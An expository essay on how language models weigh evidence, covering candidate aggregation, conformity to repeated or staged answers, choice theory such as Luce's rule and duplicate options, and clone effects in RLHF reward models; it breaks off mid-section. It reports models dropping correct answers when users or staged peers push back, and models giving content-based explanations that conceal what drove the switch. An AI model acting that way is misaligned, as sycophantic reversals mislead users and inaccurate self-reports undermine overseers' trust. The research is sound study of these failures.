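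Samples from one model are usually only partly independent of each other. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) found that when such samples are wrong, they often share the same wrong answer, and that this happens more in larger models and reasoning models. Agreement among samples from one model is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among solvers with different weaknesses.

### The weight that models give their own first view

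To compare real models with Bayes' rule, Kawada and Kellis measured how probable each answer was to a model before and after it saw a candidate. They ran more than ten million trials on twelve models from four families, and summarise the results as

$$p(y) \propto q(y)^{w}\, e^{\phi(y)}.$$

Here $q(y)$ is the model's initial probability for answer $y$, and $\phi(y)$ is the push from the candidate, which is zero for every other answer. The exponent $w$ is the weight on the model's initial view. Bayes' rule requires it to be 1, but on arithmetic problems it was between 0.20 and 0.65 in all nine models with a reported value.

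A low weight matters most when the model starts out confident. Suppose it favours A over B by 99 to 1, and the 70% solver from the example answers B. The odds should fall to 21 to 1. With a weight of 0.4, they fall to 1.35 to 1, so a model that was almost certain of A now barely favours it.

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) found a similar effect when models were told how accurate the advice was. Advice that contradicted a model's first answer moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule prescribes, while supporting advice moved it about 10% too far.

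It can be sensible for a model to give its first view little weight. A model that is right only 80% of the time when it reports 99% confidence should discount that confidence. But overconfidence can't explain another of Kawada and Kellis's results. In separate trials, they asked models to check a candidate answer and to solve the same problem with that candidate in view. Models adopted candidates that they had correctly rejected in 93–100% of cases on logic problems, and in up to 99.4% on some scientific ones. *Contextual Drag* (2026) had suggested that a wrong draft might keep shaping a model's reasoning even after the model had rejected it.

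Kawada and Kellis also found that the same candidates could help weaker models and harm stronger ones. Extra evidence can't lower a solver's average accuracy if the solver knows how reliable the source is and weighs the evidence correctly. So the stronger models must have given the candidates too much weight or misjudged where they came from.

### Writing a new answer from several attempts

Some developers deliberately show a model several candidate solutions to a problem, often its own, and have it write a new one. This is called aggregation. It could work better than choosing the most common answer, because a solution with a wrong final answer may still contain useful steps, and the working may show which candidate contains a mistake.

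Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models*, repeat this process. The model first writes 16 solutions. It then reads four of them, chosen at random, and writes an improved one. It does this 16 times to produce a new set. After ten rounds, the method picks one solution at random. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on two 2025 mathematics competitions with 30 problems each.

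| Method | AIME | HMMT |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 43.9% | 27.2% |
| Refining a single solution ten times | 53.3% | 39.2% |
| Aggregating four solutions once | 56.5% | 36.2% |
| Majority vote among 160 attempts | 68.3% | 35.0% |
| Recursive aggregation | 73.2% | 47.6% |

The vote uses about as many attempts as recursive aggregation, but the model doesn't read any candidates. Voting achieves five-sixths of aggregation's gain over a single attempt on AIME, but less than two-fifths on HMMT. On a multiple-choice knowledge test, voting did slightly better than aggregation (48.2% against 47.4%). Aggregation also raised the score of Gemini 3 Flash, a larger commercial model, from 37.8% to 59.3% on the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning.

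Accuracy rose over the rounds towards the share of problems with at least one correct solution in the set. Venkatraman and colleagues treat that share as an upper bound. This suggests that much of the gain comes from spreading correct answers already in the set, although in one of their examples the model combined correct steps from imperfect solutions.

A simpler version produced smaller gains. Li, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Generate a Better Answer by Aggregating Their Own Responses*, had a model write three solutions, then write a fourth after seeing the first three. GPT-4o mini, now an old model, scored 78.3% on a set of mathematics problems this way, compared with 77.3% for a vote among four attempts and 76.5% for a single attempt. Aggregation is more useful where voting is impossible, as with open-ended instructions, where the same model's win rate against a reference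 model rose from 48.0% to 55.9%.

Models can also choose one of the candidates instead of writing a new solution, but they may need training to do this well. In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N*, Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues (2026) gave a model with 1.7 billion parameters eight of its own solutions to each AIME problem. Before training, it chose a correct solution 38.3% of the time, barely above its 37.9% accuracy with a single attempt. After training on choices between correct and incorrect solutions, it reached 54.2%, just above the 52.6% from a majority vote.

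### What the candidates add to a second attempt

A model that aggregates candidate solutions also gets another attempt at the problem. If it answers correctly after reading four wrong solutions, it may have combined their useful steps, or it may have ignored them and solved the problem itself. *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve* (Farmanfarmaian, 2026) separates these possibilities by adding a fresh solve, in which the same model attempts the problem again without seeing any candidates.

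The experiment used Qwen3-4B and the same 60 competition problems. Farmanfarmaian built 472 sets of four candidate solutions, grouped them by how many were correct, and compared five ways of answering. In three of them, the model read the full candidates, read only their final answers, or solved the problem from scratch. The other two picked an existing answer, either by vote or with an oracle that chose a correct candidate if there was one.

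| Correct candidates out of four | Full candidates | Final answers only | Fresh solve | Vote | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 18.6% | 27.7% | 0% | 0% |
| One | 67.2% | 53.9% | 43.0% | 15.6% | 100% |
| Two or more | 88.7% | 71.0% | 59.7% | 96.0% | 100% |

Sets with more wrong candidates tend to come from harder problems, so the accuracy of the fresh solve changes from row to row and the useful comparison is within a row. Reading the candidates lowered accuracy by 12 percentage points when all were wrong and raised it by 29 when at least two were correct. With one correct candidate, the estimated gain was 24 points, but it didn't pass the planned statistical test. When at least two were correct, voting scored higher than aggregation and didn't require another run of the model, but the difference in scores was also inconclusive.

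Even an ideal reasoner would lose accuracy on all-wrong sets, because it wouldn't know that all the candidates were wrong. The loss there therefore counts less against aggregation than it might seem to, and the better measure is average accuracy over the sets a model encounters in practice. If we leave aside sets with exactly one correct candidate, aggregation beats a fresh solve on these figures unless more than about 70% of the remaining sets are all wrong. Farmanfarmaian chose the proportions in the experiment, so we can't use them to estimate how common all-wrong sets are in practice.

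The model's response is harder to defend when the candidates are off-topic. In a later run, Farmanfarmaian replaced the wrong candidates with solutions of similar length to other problems. These contain almost no evidence about the original problem, so they should have made no difference. Accuracy was 29.1% when the model solved the problem afresh, 17.3% with wrong candidates for the right problem, and 12.7% with the unrelated solutions. Of the 192 wrong outputs in the unrelated condition, 104 matched an answer in the unrelated solutions. The length of the prompt or the instruction to evaluate solutions may explain some of the drop, but the matches suggest that the displayed answers also contributed.

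Matches with on-topic candidates are harder to interpret, because a model tends to repeat its own mistakes. On AIME sets where every candidate was wrong, 84.5% of the aggregator's wrong answers matched a candidate, but so did 37.1% of the wrong answers from fresh attempts. Farmanfarmaian therefore changed the displayed final answers and left the working alone. The model then gave one of the new values about 7 percentage points more often than before. Hiding the final answers didn't measurably improve accuracy, perhaps because the working still mentioned them.

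Part of the explanation may be that the model does less work of its own. When all the candidates were wrong, it wrote about 1,700 tokens after reading them, compared with about 8,300 when solving the problem from scratch. Writing less saves time when the candidates are good. The model can also combine candidates. On artificial problems whose answer was the sum of two numbers, each found in a different wrong solution, it succeeded 76.7% of the time. It never succeeded without seeing the full solutions.

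These results come from one model with 4 billion parameters. The all-wrong comparison depends on about 20 problems where the two methods differed, and it only narrowly passed its statistical test. The candidates also stopped at their first answer, which removed any later corrections. A version of the model trained for reasoning had too few all-wrong sets to show whether the loss persists.

A model's own earlier work can have a similar effect. *AhaPro* (2026) tested two newer models, Qwen 3.7 Plus and Qwen 3.8 Max, on picture puzzles at points where they held a wrong interpretation. Removing their earlier reasoning but keeping a summary of the evidence against that interpretation made them 32 and 39 percentage points less likely to stick with it. But the share of correct answers rose only slightly, and the models made more errors on puzzles they had interpreted correctly. Having the model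 answer before it sees any candidates avoids some of these problems but has a drawback that a later section considers.

### A repeated answer with no author

A model can check the working in a candidate solution, but in conformity experiments it usually sees only that others gave a different answer. Researchers often interpret a switch as deference to the group. However, these prompts both name a speaker and repeat an answer, so either could cause the switch. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) tested what happens when nobody is named.

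Hu and Qu gave six open models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, multiple-choice questions from seven datasets. After each model answered, they left its answer in the conversation, inserted a block of text and asked again. In the main condition, the block contained six lines reading "The answer is X", where X was the wrong option to which the model had given the highest probability. They told the model only that this text had appeared before the final answer. They always took the most probable option as the model's answer, so random sampling couldn't cause a change.

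| Inserted text | Correct answers that became wrong |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% |
| Six assertions of an option that doesn't exist | 15.2% |
| Six numbered people giving the same wrong answer | 57.4% |
| The same wrong answer six times, with no source | 66.5% |
| A panel of six experts giving the same wrong answer | 79.4% |

Most of the effect remained when the repeated answer wasn't attributed to anyone, and attributing it to numbered people made the effect weaker. The control with a non-existent option, such as "(E)" on a question with four options, shows that the repeated lines must name an answer the model can give. Rewording each line made almost no difference (65.9%). When Hu and Qu hid the options from two of the models and let them write freely, the rate was 75.4%, but just asking the models to double-check already produced about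 49% in that setting.

A high rate of harmful revision doesn't by itself violate Bayes' rule, because the experimenters showed a wrong answer every time the model was right. The model in the opening example would switch on every such question if it believed the answer came from the 70% solver. To judge these results, we need to know how reliable a source would have to be to justify the switches.

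In the harmful revisions, the models had initially given the correct answer an average probability of 0.90 and the suggested answer 0.06. The inserted text would have to multiply the odds of the suggested answer by 15 just to make the two equally likely. On a four-option question with evenly spread errors, that requires a source that is right 83% of the time. Models that were initially more than 99% confident still switched in 52–70% of cases, and justifying those switches would require a source that is right at least 97% of the time. Nothing in the prompt justified so much trust. If the models were overconfident at first, as they may have been, a less reliable source could justify switching. But they were just as confident afterwards, giving their new wrong answers an average probability of 0.92.

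A more charitable reading is that an unexplained answer in a prompt looks like an answer key. Hu and Qu tested something close to this on two of the models and two datasets by adding a short label to each line. The lines changed 97.0% of correct answers when unlabelled, 98.9% when labelled as a retrieved reference, and 52.0% when labelled as an unrelated random string. The stated source therefore affected the models' answers, as it should. But a random string is no evidence, and lines labelled that way still changed far more answers than a request to double-check, which changed only 7.5% for the same models and datasets.

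Hu and Qu also compared repetition with distinct speakers:

| Number of lines | Different named speakers | Same line repeated, no source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.3% | 91.6% |
| 2 | 67.2% | 83.0% |
| 3 | 68.6% | 81.4% |
| 6 | 62.7% | 74.7% |

Repetition didn't increase the effect, so these models weren't counting copies as extra votes. They erred by giving the first line too much weight. Additional speakers, who might have been independent, raised the rate only up to a point, and six speakers had less effect than two. The models didn't respond to either copies or speakers as Bayes' rule requires. A system that treats agreement among agents as independent confirmation would make a different mistake if the agents had all read the same document. Model judges that see other judges' verdicts have a similar problem, discussed in a later section.

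When all six lines gave the correct answer without a source, models that had already chosen that answer abandoned it 25.7% of the time. This is perhaps the oddest result, because supporting evidence should never make an answer less likely. Six neutral reminders led models to switch 19.7% of the time, so most of this effect is probably general instability when these small models read extra text. The 66.5% figure therefore also includes some switches that have little to do with the suggested answer.

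The models' explanations didn't reveal what caused the revisions. When Hu and Qu asked about harmful revisions made without a named source, the models gave reasons based on the content of the question in 95.0% of explanations and acknowledged reconsidering their answer in only 1.4%.

### Misleading a model and correcting it

Seeing other answers can also lead a model to correct a wrong answer, which is a beneficial revision. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) measured harmful and beneficial revisions in four small open models, using six simulated peers. When all six peers gave the same wrong answer, the rate of harmful revision was 62.9%, 47 percentage points higher than the 15.6% seen with a mixed group. When all six gave the correct answer, the rate of beneficial revision was 51.5%, up 19 points from 32.7% with a mixed group.

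Qu and colleagues point out that models can only make a beneficial revision on questions they first got wrong, which are probably harder. The comparison also depends on the baseline, a mixed group in which three peers gave the correct answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. The correct answer already had the most support in that group, which left unanimous peers less room to improve on the baseline and more room to do harm.

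Hu and Qu used the same pool of questions, with a request to double-check as the baseline, and the asymmetry almost disappears in their figures. Unattributed wrong answers raised harmful revision by 56 points, from 10.3% to 66.5%. Unattributed correct answers raised beneficial revision by 55.5 points, from 7.6% to 63.1%. The two experiments don't match exactly, because Hu and Qu used a slightly different set of models and suggested each model's most tempting wrong answer. Even so, whether models are easier to mislead than to correct seems to depend a good deal on the choice of baseline.

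A model that followed right and wrong suggestions equally often would still fall short of the Bayesian standard. Models are usually less confident when they are wrong, so the same evidence should correct them more often than it misleads them. In Qu and colleagues' experiment, neither Qwen2.5-7B nor Gemma-2-9B appears to have distinguished good suggestions from bad ones. Qwen2.5-7B followed unanimous peers in 95.5% of the cases where the peers were wrong and 98.2% of those where they were right. Gemma-2-9B followed them in only 18.4% and 5.0% of these cases, respectively.

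Making a model less likely to change its answer also makes it reject more corrections. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) found this trade-off across six methods for reducing conformity. Only letting models reason improved both their resistance to wrong answers and their acceptance of corrections, and only on subjects where they could reliably work out the answers. This makes sense, since a model that can check a suggestion doesn't need a general policy of trusting or ignoring suggestions.

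### Larger models, and real disagreement

The small open models in these conformity experiments are far behind current ones, but frontier models also move towards other people's answers, some much more than others. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested six frontier models with a version of Solomon Asch's classic experiments, in which people often repeated a group's plainly wrong answer. When ten other participants gave an answer that the model itself sometimes gave when asked alone, Claude Opus 5.5 gave that answer 33 percentage points more often, and Gemini 3.8 Flash 73 points more often. When the participants gave a far-fetched answer, no model moved by more than 2 points.

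This difference is roughly what Bayes' rule predicts. Adding 3 nats to an answer's log-odds raises its probability from 30% to 90%, but from 0.1% to only 2%. The size of the shift is harder to judge, because the right size depends on how independent and well informed the model should assume the other participants are.

*Geometric Parrots* (Jawaid, Hanif et al., 2026) tested ten commercially hosted models on geometry and physics questions. A computer program generated the images together with the correct answers, so the study could precisely measure both harmful revisions (right to wrong) and beneficial ones (wrong to right). In one experiment, a user contradicted the model or expressed doubt. This led models to abandon between 6% and 73% of their correct answers, after subtracting the changes that occurred without a challenge. Six of the ten models had a higher rate of harmful revision than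 of beneficial revision.

Some of these failures involved simple questions, such as how many blocks are in a stack. When challenged, Claude Sonnet 5 gave up 71% of its correct answers to these questions, while Grok 4.6 gave up 2%. A user's unsupported claim shouldn't outweigh a count that the model can repeat. But Jawaid and colleagues set reasoning effort to low or none wherever they could, so the models might do better with more time to check.

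Their other experiment compared natural with staged agreement. Each model answered an open-ended question with a short justification, then saw three replies before answering again. In the natural condition, these were real replies from other models. In the staged condition, one answer and its justification appeared three times, each time under a different peer's name. The table shows results for four of the ten models, with rates in percentage points above a control without peers.

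| Model | Natural: harmful | Natural: beneficial | Staged: harmful | Staged: beneficial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5.7 | 8.7 | 9.9 | 77.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.2 | 23.5 | 12.0 | 78.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 6.0 | 10.9 | 16.2 | 82.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 14.8 | 32.7 | 61.3 | 84.4 |

Natural disagreement corrected all ten models at a higher rate than it misled them, and for five of them the harm was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Staged agreement did far more harm, but every model still made beneficial revisions at a higher rate than harmful ones. That is partly because the staged peers gave the correct answer whenever the model had been wrong and a plausible wrong answer whenever it had been right, whereas real peers often share the model's mistakes.

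The harmful rate applies to questions the model first got right and the beneficial rate to those it got wrong, so their combined effect on accuracy depends on how often the model was right to begin with. Suppose a model with GPT-5.6 Luna's rates starts with 60 correct answers out of 100. After seeing natural peers, it would lose about 9 of these and correct about 13 of the other 40. With staged peers, it would lose 37 and correct 34, so its accuracy would fall slightly.

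By the Bayesian standard, the three staged replies should count as one, since their identical wording suggests copying. Peers who always contradict the model are also poor evidence, because on a question with two possible answers they would give the other one whatever the truth was. The models couldn't know that the peers would always contradict them, but they could check the justification. Gemini 3.8 Flash seems to have done so with some success, adopting the staged answer far more often when it was correct than when it was wrong. Part of that gap may reflect lower confidence on questions it had got wrong. GPT-5.6 Luna accepted most staged answers whether or not they were correct, so being able to check the justification did little to protect it.

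## How duplicate options should be counted

Just as three copies of one reply should count as a single piece of evidence, a duplicate option shouldn't take probability away from the other options, because it gives the chooser nothing new to pick. Under Luce's rule a duplicate does take probability from them, and here independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) gives the wrong result.

The economist Gérard Debreu raised this objection in 1960, in a review of Luce's book. His example used one recording of a Debussy quartet and two of a Beethoven symphony, each under a different conductor, but the objection became famous in a version with buses, which *Debreu's choice model* restates. Suppose a commuter is equally likely to take the train or a red bus. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its colour, which the commuter doesn't care about. All three options have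 the same strength, so Luce's rule gives each a probability of one third.

| | Train | Red bus | Blue bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the blue bus | 1/2 | 1/2 | – |
| After, under Luce's rule | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| After, if the commuter ignores colour | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Painting a bus a different color shouldn't make a commuter take the train less often, so the last row is the sensible one. But it violates IIA, because the odds of choosing the train over the red bus change from 1:1 to 2:1.

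Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014), in *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization*, give a version with three buses. When only one bus and the train are available, the commuter takes the bus 60% of the time. When all three buses are available, each gets 20% and the train gets 40%. The train is now the most likely single choice, although the commuter would usually take any one of the buses over it. If a model had these probabilities, software that acts on its most probable option would pick the train when all three buses are listed and the bus when only one is, which violates alpha. Adding up the probabilities of the buses first would avoid this mistake, but the software would have to know which options are duplicates.

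Whether two options are duplicates depends on the chooser as well as the options. A red bus and a blue bus aren't duplicates for someone who cares about colour. Gul and colleagues therefore define duplicates by behaviour, counting two options as duplicates if replacing one with the other never changes the probability of choosing any of the remaining options.

### Elimination by aspects

In 1972 the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed a way of choosing that handles the buses correctly. He called it elimination by aspects, where an aspect is any feature that an option may have, such as being a bus. Each aspect has a weight for how much it matters to the chooser. The procedure has four steps:

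1. Consider the aspects that at least one remaining option has, leaving out any that all of them share.
2. Pick one of these aspects at random, with probability proportional to its weight.
3. Discard every option that lacks it.
4. Repeat until one option is left.

To apply this to the commuter, let "train" have weight 1, "bus" weight $1-\varepsilon$, and "red" and "blue" weight $\varepsilon$ each. The aspects of each vehicle then add up to 1, so any two vehicles split the choice evenly. With all three available, the train wins only if the commuter picks "train" first, which has probability

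$$P(\text{train}) = \frac{1}{1 + (1-\varepsilon) + 2\varepsilon} = \frac{1}{2+\varepsilon}.$$

If colour hardly matters, $\varepsilon$ is close to 0 and the train is still chosen about half the time. The rest of the time, the commuter picks "bus", discards the train, and then chooses between the buses by colour, so each bus gets about a quarter. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, the train's share falls to 45%. If $\varepsilon$ is 1, the buses have nothing in common and the train gets one third, as under Luce's rule. The procedure therefore treats duplication as a matter of degree. This suits written answers, which are more often partly alike than identical.

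People seem to choose this way in some situations but not others. Exploring Economics' *the quirks of human decisions* reports that in Tversky's own test, the theory fitted complex choices but not simple judgements about dots.

Elimination by aspects also works poorly when several options together duplicate another one. In an example from Gul and colleagues, one large airline flies to two cities, and two small airlines each fly to a different one of those cities. A traveller is equally likely to want either city and doesn't care about the airline. When only one small airline is available, the large one gets three quarters of the choices, because it gets all the trips to the city that only it serves and half the trips to the other. When both small airlines are available, it gets half the trips to each city, and so half of the choices. Luce's rule would give it 3/5, because odds of 3 to 1 against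 each rival imply strengths of 3, 1 and 1. Gul and colleagues show that no version of elimination by aspects comes close to the traveller's choices. Their alternative, the attribute rule, first picks an attribute (here, a city) in proportion to its value and then picks among the options that have it. The same pattern could arise with text if one draft makes two points and two other drafts each make a different one of them.

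### Reward models that learn from lists

Developers also use Luce's rule to train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between responses, and a reward model learns to give responses scores that predict those choices. Developers then train the language model to write responses that score highly. They typically fit the reward model by assuming that people choose by Luce's rule and that a response with score $r$ has strength $e^{r}$. For choices between two responses, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

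*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with three guesses at a person's favourite pet: "dog", "cat" and "feline". Half of the people prefer dogs and half prefer cats. If "dog" and "cat" have equal scores, the reward model correctly predicts an even split. Adding "feline" with the same score changes the prediction to one third each, although half of the people would still choose "dog".

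The more serious problem appears when a reward model learns its scores from such choices. Suppose that 60% of people prefer cats, and that they choose at random between "cat" and "feline". The choices are then 30% "cat", 30% "feline" and 40% "dog". Luce's rule can match these figures only if

$$r_{\text{dog}} - r_{\text{cat}} = \ln\frac{0.4}{0.3} \approx 0.29.$$

So "dog" gets the highest score, and the language model learns to give the answer most people don't want. If people had chosen between "dog" and "cat" alone, the score for "dog" minus the score for "cat" would have been $\ln(0.4/0.6)$, or about −0.41, and "cat" would have scored higher. The reward model gives "cat" and "feline" lower scores because they split the choices of people who wanted that answer. Training on these scores therefore favors answers that had few similar competitors.

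Xu and colleagues work out when this reverses the result in a model with two kinds of people and two kinds of response. Let $\zeta$ be the share of the language model's responses that are of the more popular kind, and suppose that the language model writes every list of $k$ responses. Among lists that contain both kinds, the popular kind makes up on average

$$F(\zeta) = \frac{\zeta - \zeta^k}{1 - \zeta^k - (1-\zeta)^k}$$

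of the responses. Training goes wrong if this is larger than the share of people who prefer that kind. With pairs, $F$ is always one half, so a majority preference is safe. With lists of four and $\zeta = 0.8$, it is 66%, so a majority of 60% isn't enough. The risk is greater for a language model that already writes mostly popular responses, because they then compete with each other more often.

In this analysis the popular kind of response disappears completely as the data grow, partly because Xu and colleagues set up the training so that the penalty for moving away from the original language model matters less with more data. A fixed penalty would make the shift away from popular responses smaller, but still in the wrong direction.

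They also tested a real reward model, built on a small version of Google's PaLM 2, with the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 wrote short answers and GPT-4 wrote more informative ones. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators, with instructions to look for a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one 70% of the time. It chose one of the GPT-4 answers about 70% of the time, however many were listed.

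After training on 800 pairs, the reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test pairs and almost always scored GPT-4's answer higher. After training on 800 lists with one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, its accuracy fell below 50% and it tended to score GPT-3.5's answer higher. As with the pets, GPT-4's 70% share was split among three answers, leaving each with about 23%, less than the 30% for the single GPT-3.5 answer. The experiment used simulated annotators and a single question, though Xu and colleagues say other questions gave similar results.

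#### Which training methods have the problem

In Xu and colleagues' model, standard RLHF fails only when people choose from three or more responses. The same is true of direct preference optimization, which trains the language model on the choices without a separate reward model. Two other methods, inclusive learning and sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC), can fail even with pairs, because they use the language model's probability of writing a response as that response's strength.

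For example, suppose that 60% of people prefer one idea to another, and that there are 10 ways to phrase the first and 100 to phrase the second. Inclusive learning makes each phrasing of the first idea 1.5 times as likely as each phrasing of the second. The first idea's total probability is then 15/(15 + 100), or 13%, when it should be 60%. Xu and colleagues expect this to favour long responses, since a long response can usually be phrased in more ways than a short one.

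They suggest that developers could turn each choice from a list into several pairwise choices, but warn that this may have flaws of its own. The result depends on how the conversion is done. If developers record only that the chosen response beat each of the others, "dog" beats "cat" 40 times for every 30 times it loses, and the scores are the same as before. If people rank the whole list instead, those who prefer cats put both "cat" and "feline" above "dog", so "cat" beats "dog" 60% of the time and the problem goes away in this example.

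### Near-copies in pairwise comparisons

Comparing responses in pairs doesn't always prevent duplicates from affecting the result when people disagree in more complicated ways. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that adding a clone (a duplicate or paraphrase of an existing response) can change which response gets the highest score, even if people only compare two at a time.

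Duplicates can affect reward models because these models are linked to an old voting method, the Borda count. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reviews the result that, with unlimited data and a separate score for every response, a standard reward model ranks responses by how often people prefer them to a randomly drawn competitor. This average depends on which competitors are included, so adding a clone of one response changes the averages of all the others.

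Procaccia and colleagues give an example with a population split into three groups of 40%, 30% and 30%. Each person chooses by Luce's rule with strengths of 100, 10 and 1, but which of the responses a, b and c gets which strength depends on the group. The table shows how often each response wins, counting a comparison with itself or an exact copy as a tie.

| Response | Against a | Against b | Against c | Total | Total with a copy of c |
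|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.45 | **1.59** | 2.04 |
| b | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 1.50 | **2.14** |
| c | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 1.41 | 1.91 |

The copy adds the "Against c" column a second time. Response b does well against c and a does slightly badly, so b overtakes a, although nobody's opinion of a or b has changed. This happens because the groups disagree, and a mixture of people who each follow Luce's rule doesn't follow it as a group. If everyone had the same strengths, the reward model could recover them from enough comparisons, with or without the copy.

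#### A definition and a repair

Exact copies are easy to merge before training, but paraphrases are harder, so Procaccia and colleagues define robustness to approximate clones. They represent each response as a point in space, for instance by its embedding, a list of numbers that a model computes from the text. Let $r$ be the scores learned from the original responses and $r'$ the scores learned after adding a new response $x'$. A training method is robust if, for every tolerance $\delta > 0$, there is a distance $\varepsilon > 0$ such that whenever $x'$ lies within $\varepsilon$ of an existing response $x$,

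$$|r'(x) - r'(x')| \le \delta \quad \text{and} \quad |r'(z) - r(z)| \le \delta \text{ for every existing response } z.$$

A close enough paraphrase must therefore get nearly the same score as the original and leave all other scores nearly unchanged. The example above shows that standard reward learning fails this test even with an exact copy.

The definition applies only when the data are representative, meaning that each response's win rates in the data match those in the whole population. Procaccia and colleagues point out that stability isn't necessarily desirable otherwise. If only five people have compared two answers, showing a paraphrase of one answer to another five people provides new information about what people think of its content, so the scores should change.

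They fix this by giving each response a weight equal to the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other response in the data. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of its two responses' weights. Suppose the space is a square with sides of length 1, and responses at three of its corners have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy 0.1 away from the third response changes the first two weights to 0.34 and 0.24. The third response and its copy get 0.025 and 0.395, and their total of 0.42 is about what the third had alone. In the example with a, b and c, if c and its copy share c's original weight, the average win rates are the same as before the copy was added, and a stays first.

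Procaccia and colleagues tested this on descriptions of Paris written by GPT-4o mini, which also simulated three types of annotator who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With standard training, descriptions about romance scored highest on the original data, but those about art scored highest after the researchers added near-copies. With the weights, adding the near-copies hardly changed the scores. The experiment shows that near-copies can change the result, but the researchers acknowledge that it doesn't show how often this happens in practice. Ordinary answers to "Describe Paris" may not fall neatly into three topics.

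The repair also depends on which responses count as close. Halpern and colleagues note that the guarantee holds only for a given embedding, distance measure and space of possible responses. It also requires people's preferences to change smoothly with distance, and with some embeddings they won't. For example, two solutions to a sum might use almost the same words but give different answers, 17 and 19. If the embedding places them close together, the method will treat a right answer and a wrong one as near-copies.

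Some newer methods don't use scores. A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities for the responses, chosen so that no other set would win against it on average when people compare a response drawn from each. Halpern and colleagues report that exact clones don't affect it, but that approximate clones can, however close they are. If two near-copies do equally well against everything else but people very slightly prefer one of them, that one gets all the probability the two would have shared. This does little harm if the copies say the same thing, but it means the method isn't robust in the sense above.

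### Fixed odds and ignored duplicates

Luce's rule meets the requirement to keep the odds between two options fixed, but not the requirement to ignore duplicates. No rule can meet both in the bus example. If the train keeps its half and its odds against the red bus stay even, the red bus gets the other half, leaving nothing for the blue bus. But the blue bus would be as likely as the train if the red bus weren't running, so adding the red bus would have changed the odds between the blue bus and the train.

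Gul and colleagues resolve the conflict by weakening the first requirement. They require independence only when the options being compared have nothing in common with the options added or removed. They also require that adding a duplicate leave the probabilities of unrelated options unchanged. If the options are varied enough, the attribute rule is the only kind of rule that meets both conditions.

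How duplicates are counted affects how to interpret a test of IIA on a language model. If the added option C is unrelated to A and B and gives no information about them, the log-odds between A and B should stay the same. If C is a paraphrase of B, B should lose half of its probability to C while A keeps its probability. The log-odds should then move towards A by $\ln 2$, or about 0.69 nats, so a shift of zero would be an error. Under Luce's rule, if A and B are equally strong, adding one copy of B would raise B's total share from 1/2 to 2/3. This gives whoever writes the list a reason to add copies of an option they favor.

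Matching answers from independent solvers are an exception, since merging them would throw away the evidence in their agreement. A model that sees only a list of answers can't tell whether the solvers agreed independently or copied each other, so the prompt has to include where the answers came from.

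## How adding one option shifts the choice between the others

Most added options are related to an existing option without being copies of it. Psychologists have identified three ways such options change people's choices.

In the similarity effect, a new option takes its share mainly from the options it resembles. If two candidates for mayor would split the vote evenly, and a third enters with almost the same programme as one of them, the newcomer will take most of their votes from that candidate.

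In the attraction effect, a decoy helps the one option that is clearly better than it. The psychologist Scott Highhouse found this in 1996 in people choosing between job candidates based on their interviews and work records (recounted in Valkanova and Yordanov, 2024, *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*). For example, the candidate who interviewed best might become more popular when the shortlist gains someone with a slightly worse interview and a slightly worse work record.

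The compromise effect is the tendency to favour middle options. For example, a diner who would order a £12 bottle of wine rather than a £20 one may switch to the £20 bottle if the list also has one at £35.

The similarity and attraction effects work in opposite directions. A new option similar to an existing one takes votes from it if people are willing to choose the new one, but may win it votes if the new one is clearly worse.

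### Does the attraction effect replicate?

Researchers disagree about how common the attraction effect is outside the laboratory. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, argue that it may be restricted to artificial descriptions that give every attribute as a number, such as a toaster oven with a durability of 7.2 and an ease of cleaning of 5.5. It didn't typically occur when people tasted a drink or judged a hotel room from a photo. Yang and Lynn (2014), in *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*, report that only 11 of 91 attempts to produce it gave a reliable effect. Presenting the options in words or pictures made the effect substantially smaller.

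Simonson, in *Vices and virtues of misguided replications*, replies that these failures aren't surprising, because people may care more about something else in the choice or may not notice that one option is worse than another. He argues that the effect is common in well-designed studies, particularly when price is one of the attributes. *Pair-wise Comparison Difficulty Mediates the Attraction Effect* also treats noticing that an option is worse as central to the effect. Earlier experiments with rectangles had produced opposite results depending on whether the shapes were in a row or a triangle, and the paper attributes this to how hard it is to compare the decoy with the option that beats it. The economist Geoffrey Castillo adds that average results hide considerable differences between people.

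The effect therefore seems real, but it seems to depend on people seeing that one option beats another. A language model usually reads its options as text, often with numbers, and people show the effect most reliably when they see options in that format.

### Testing Jev with one extra label

In October 2026, Rajput and colleagues published a detailed test of Jev, the commercial model that returns a probability for each option in a list. They registered their hypotheses and fixed all the test material before taking any measurements, then made 299,463 calls for less than $7. They asked Jev to classify 1,000 messages to a bank, 1,000 requests on a wider range of subjects, and 500 news stories.

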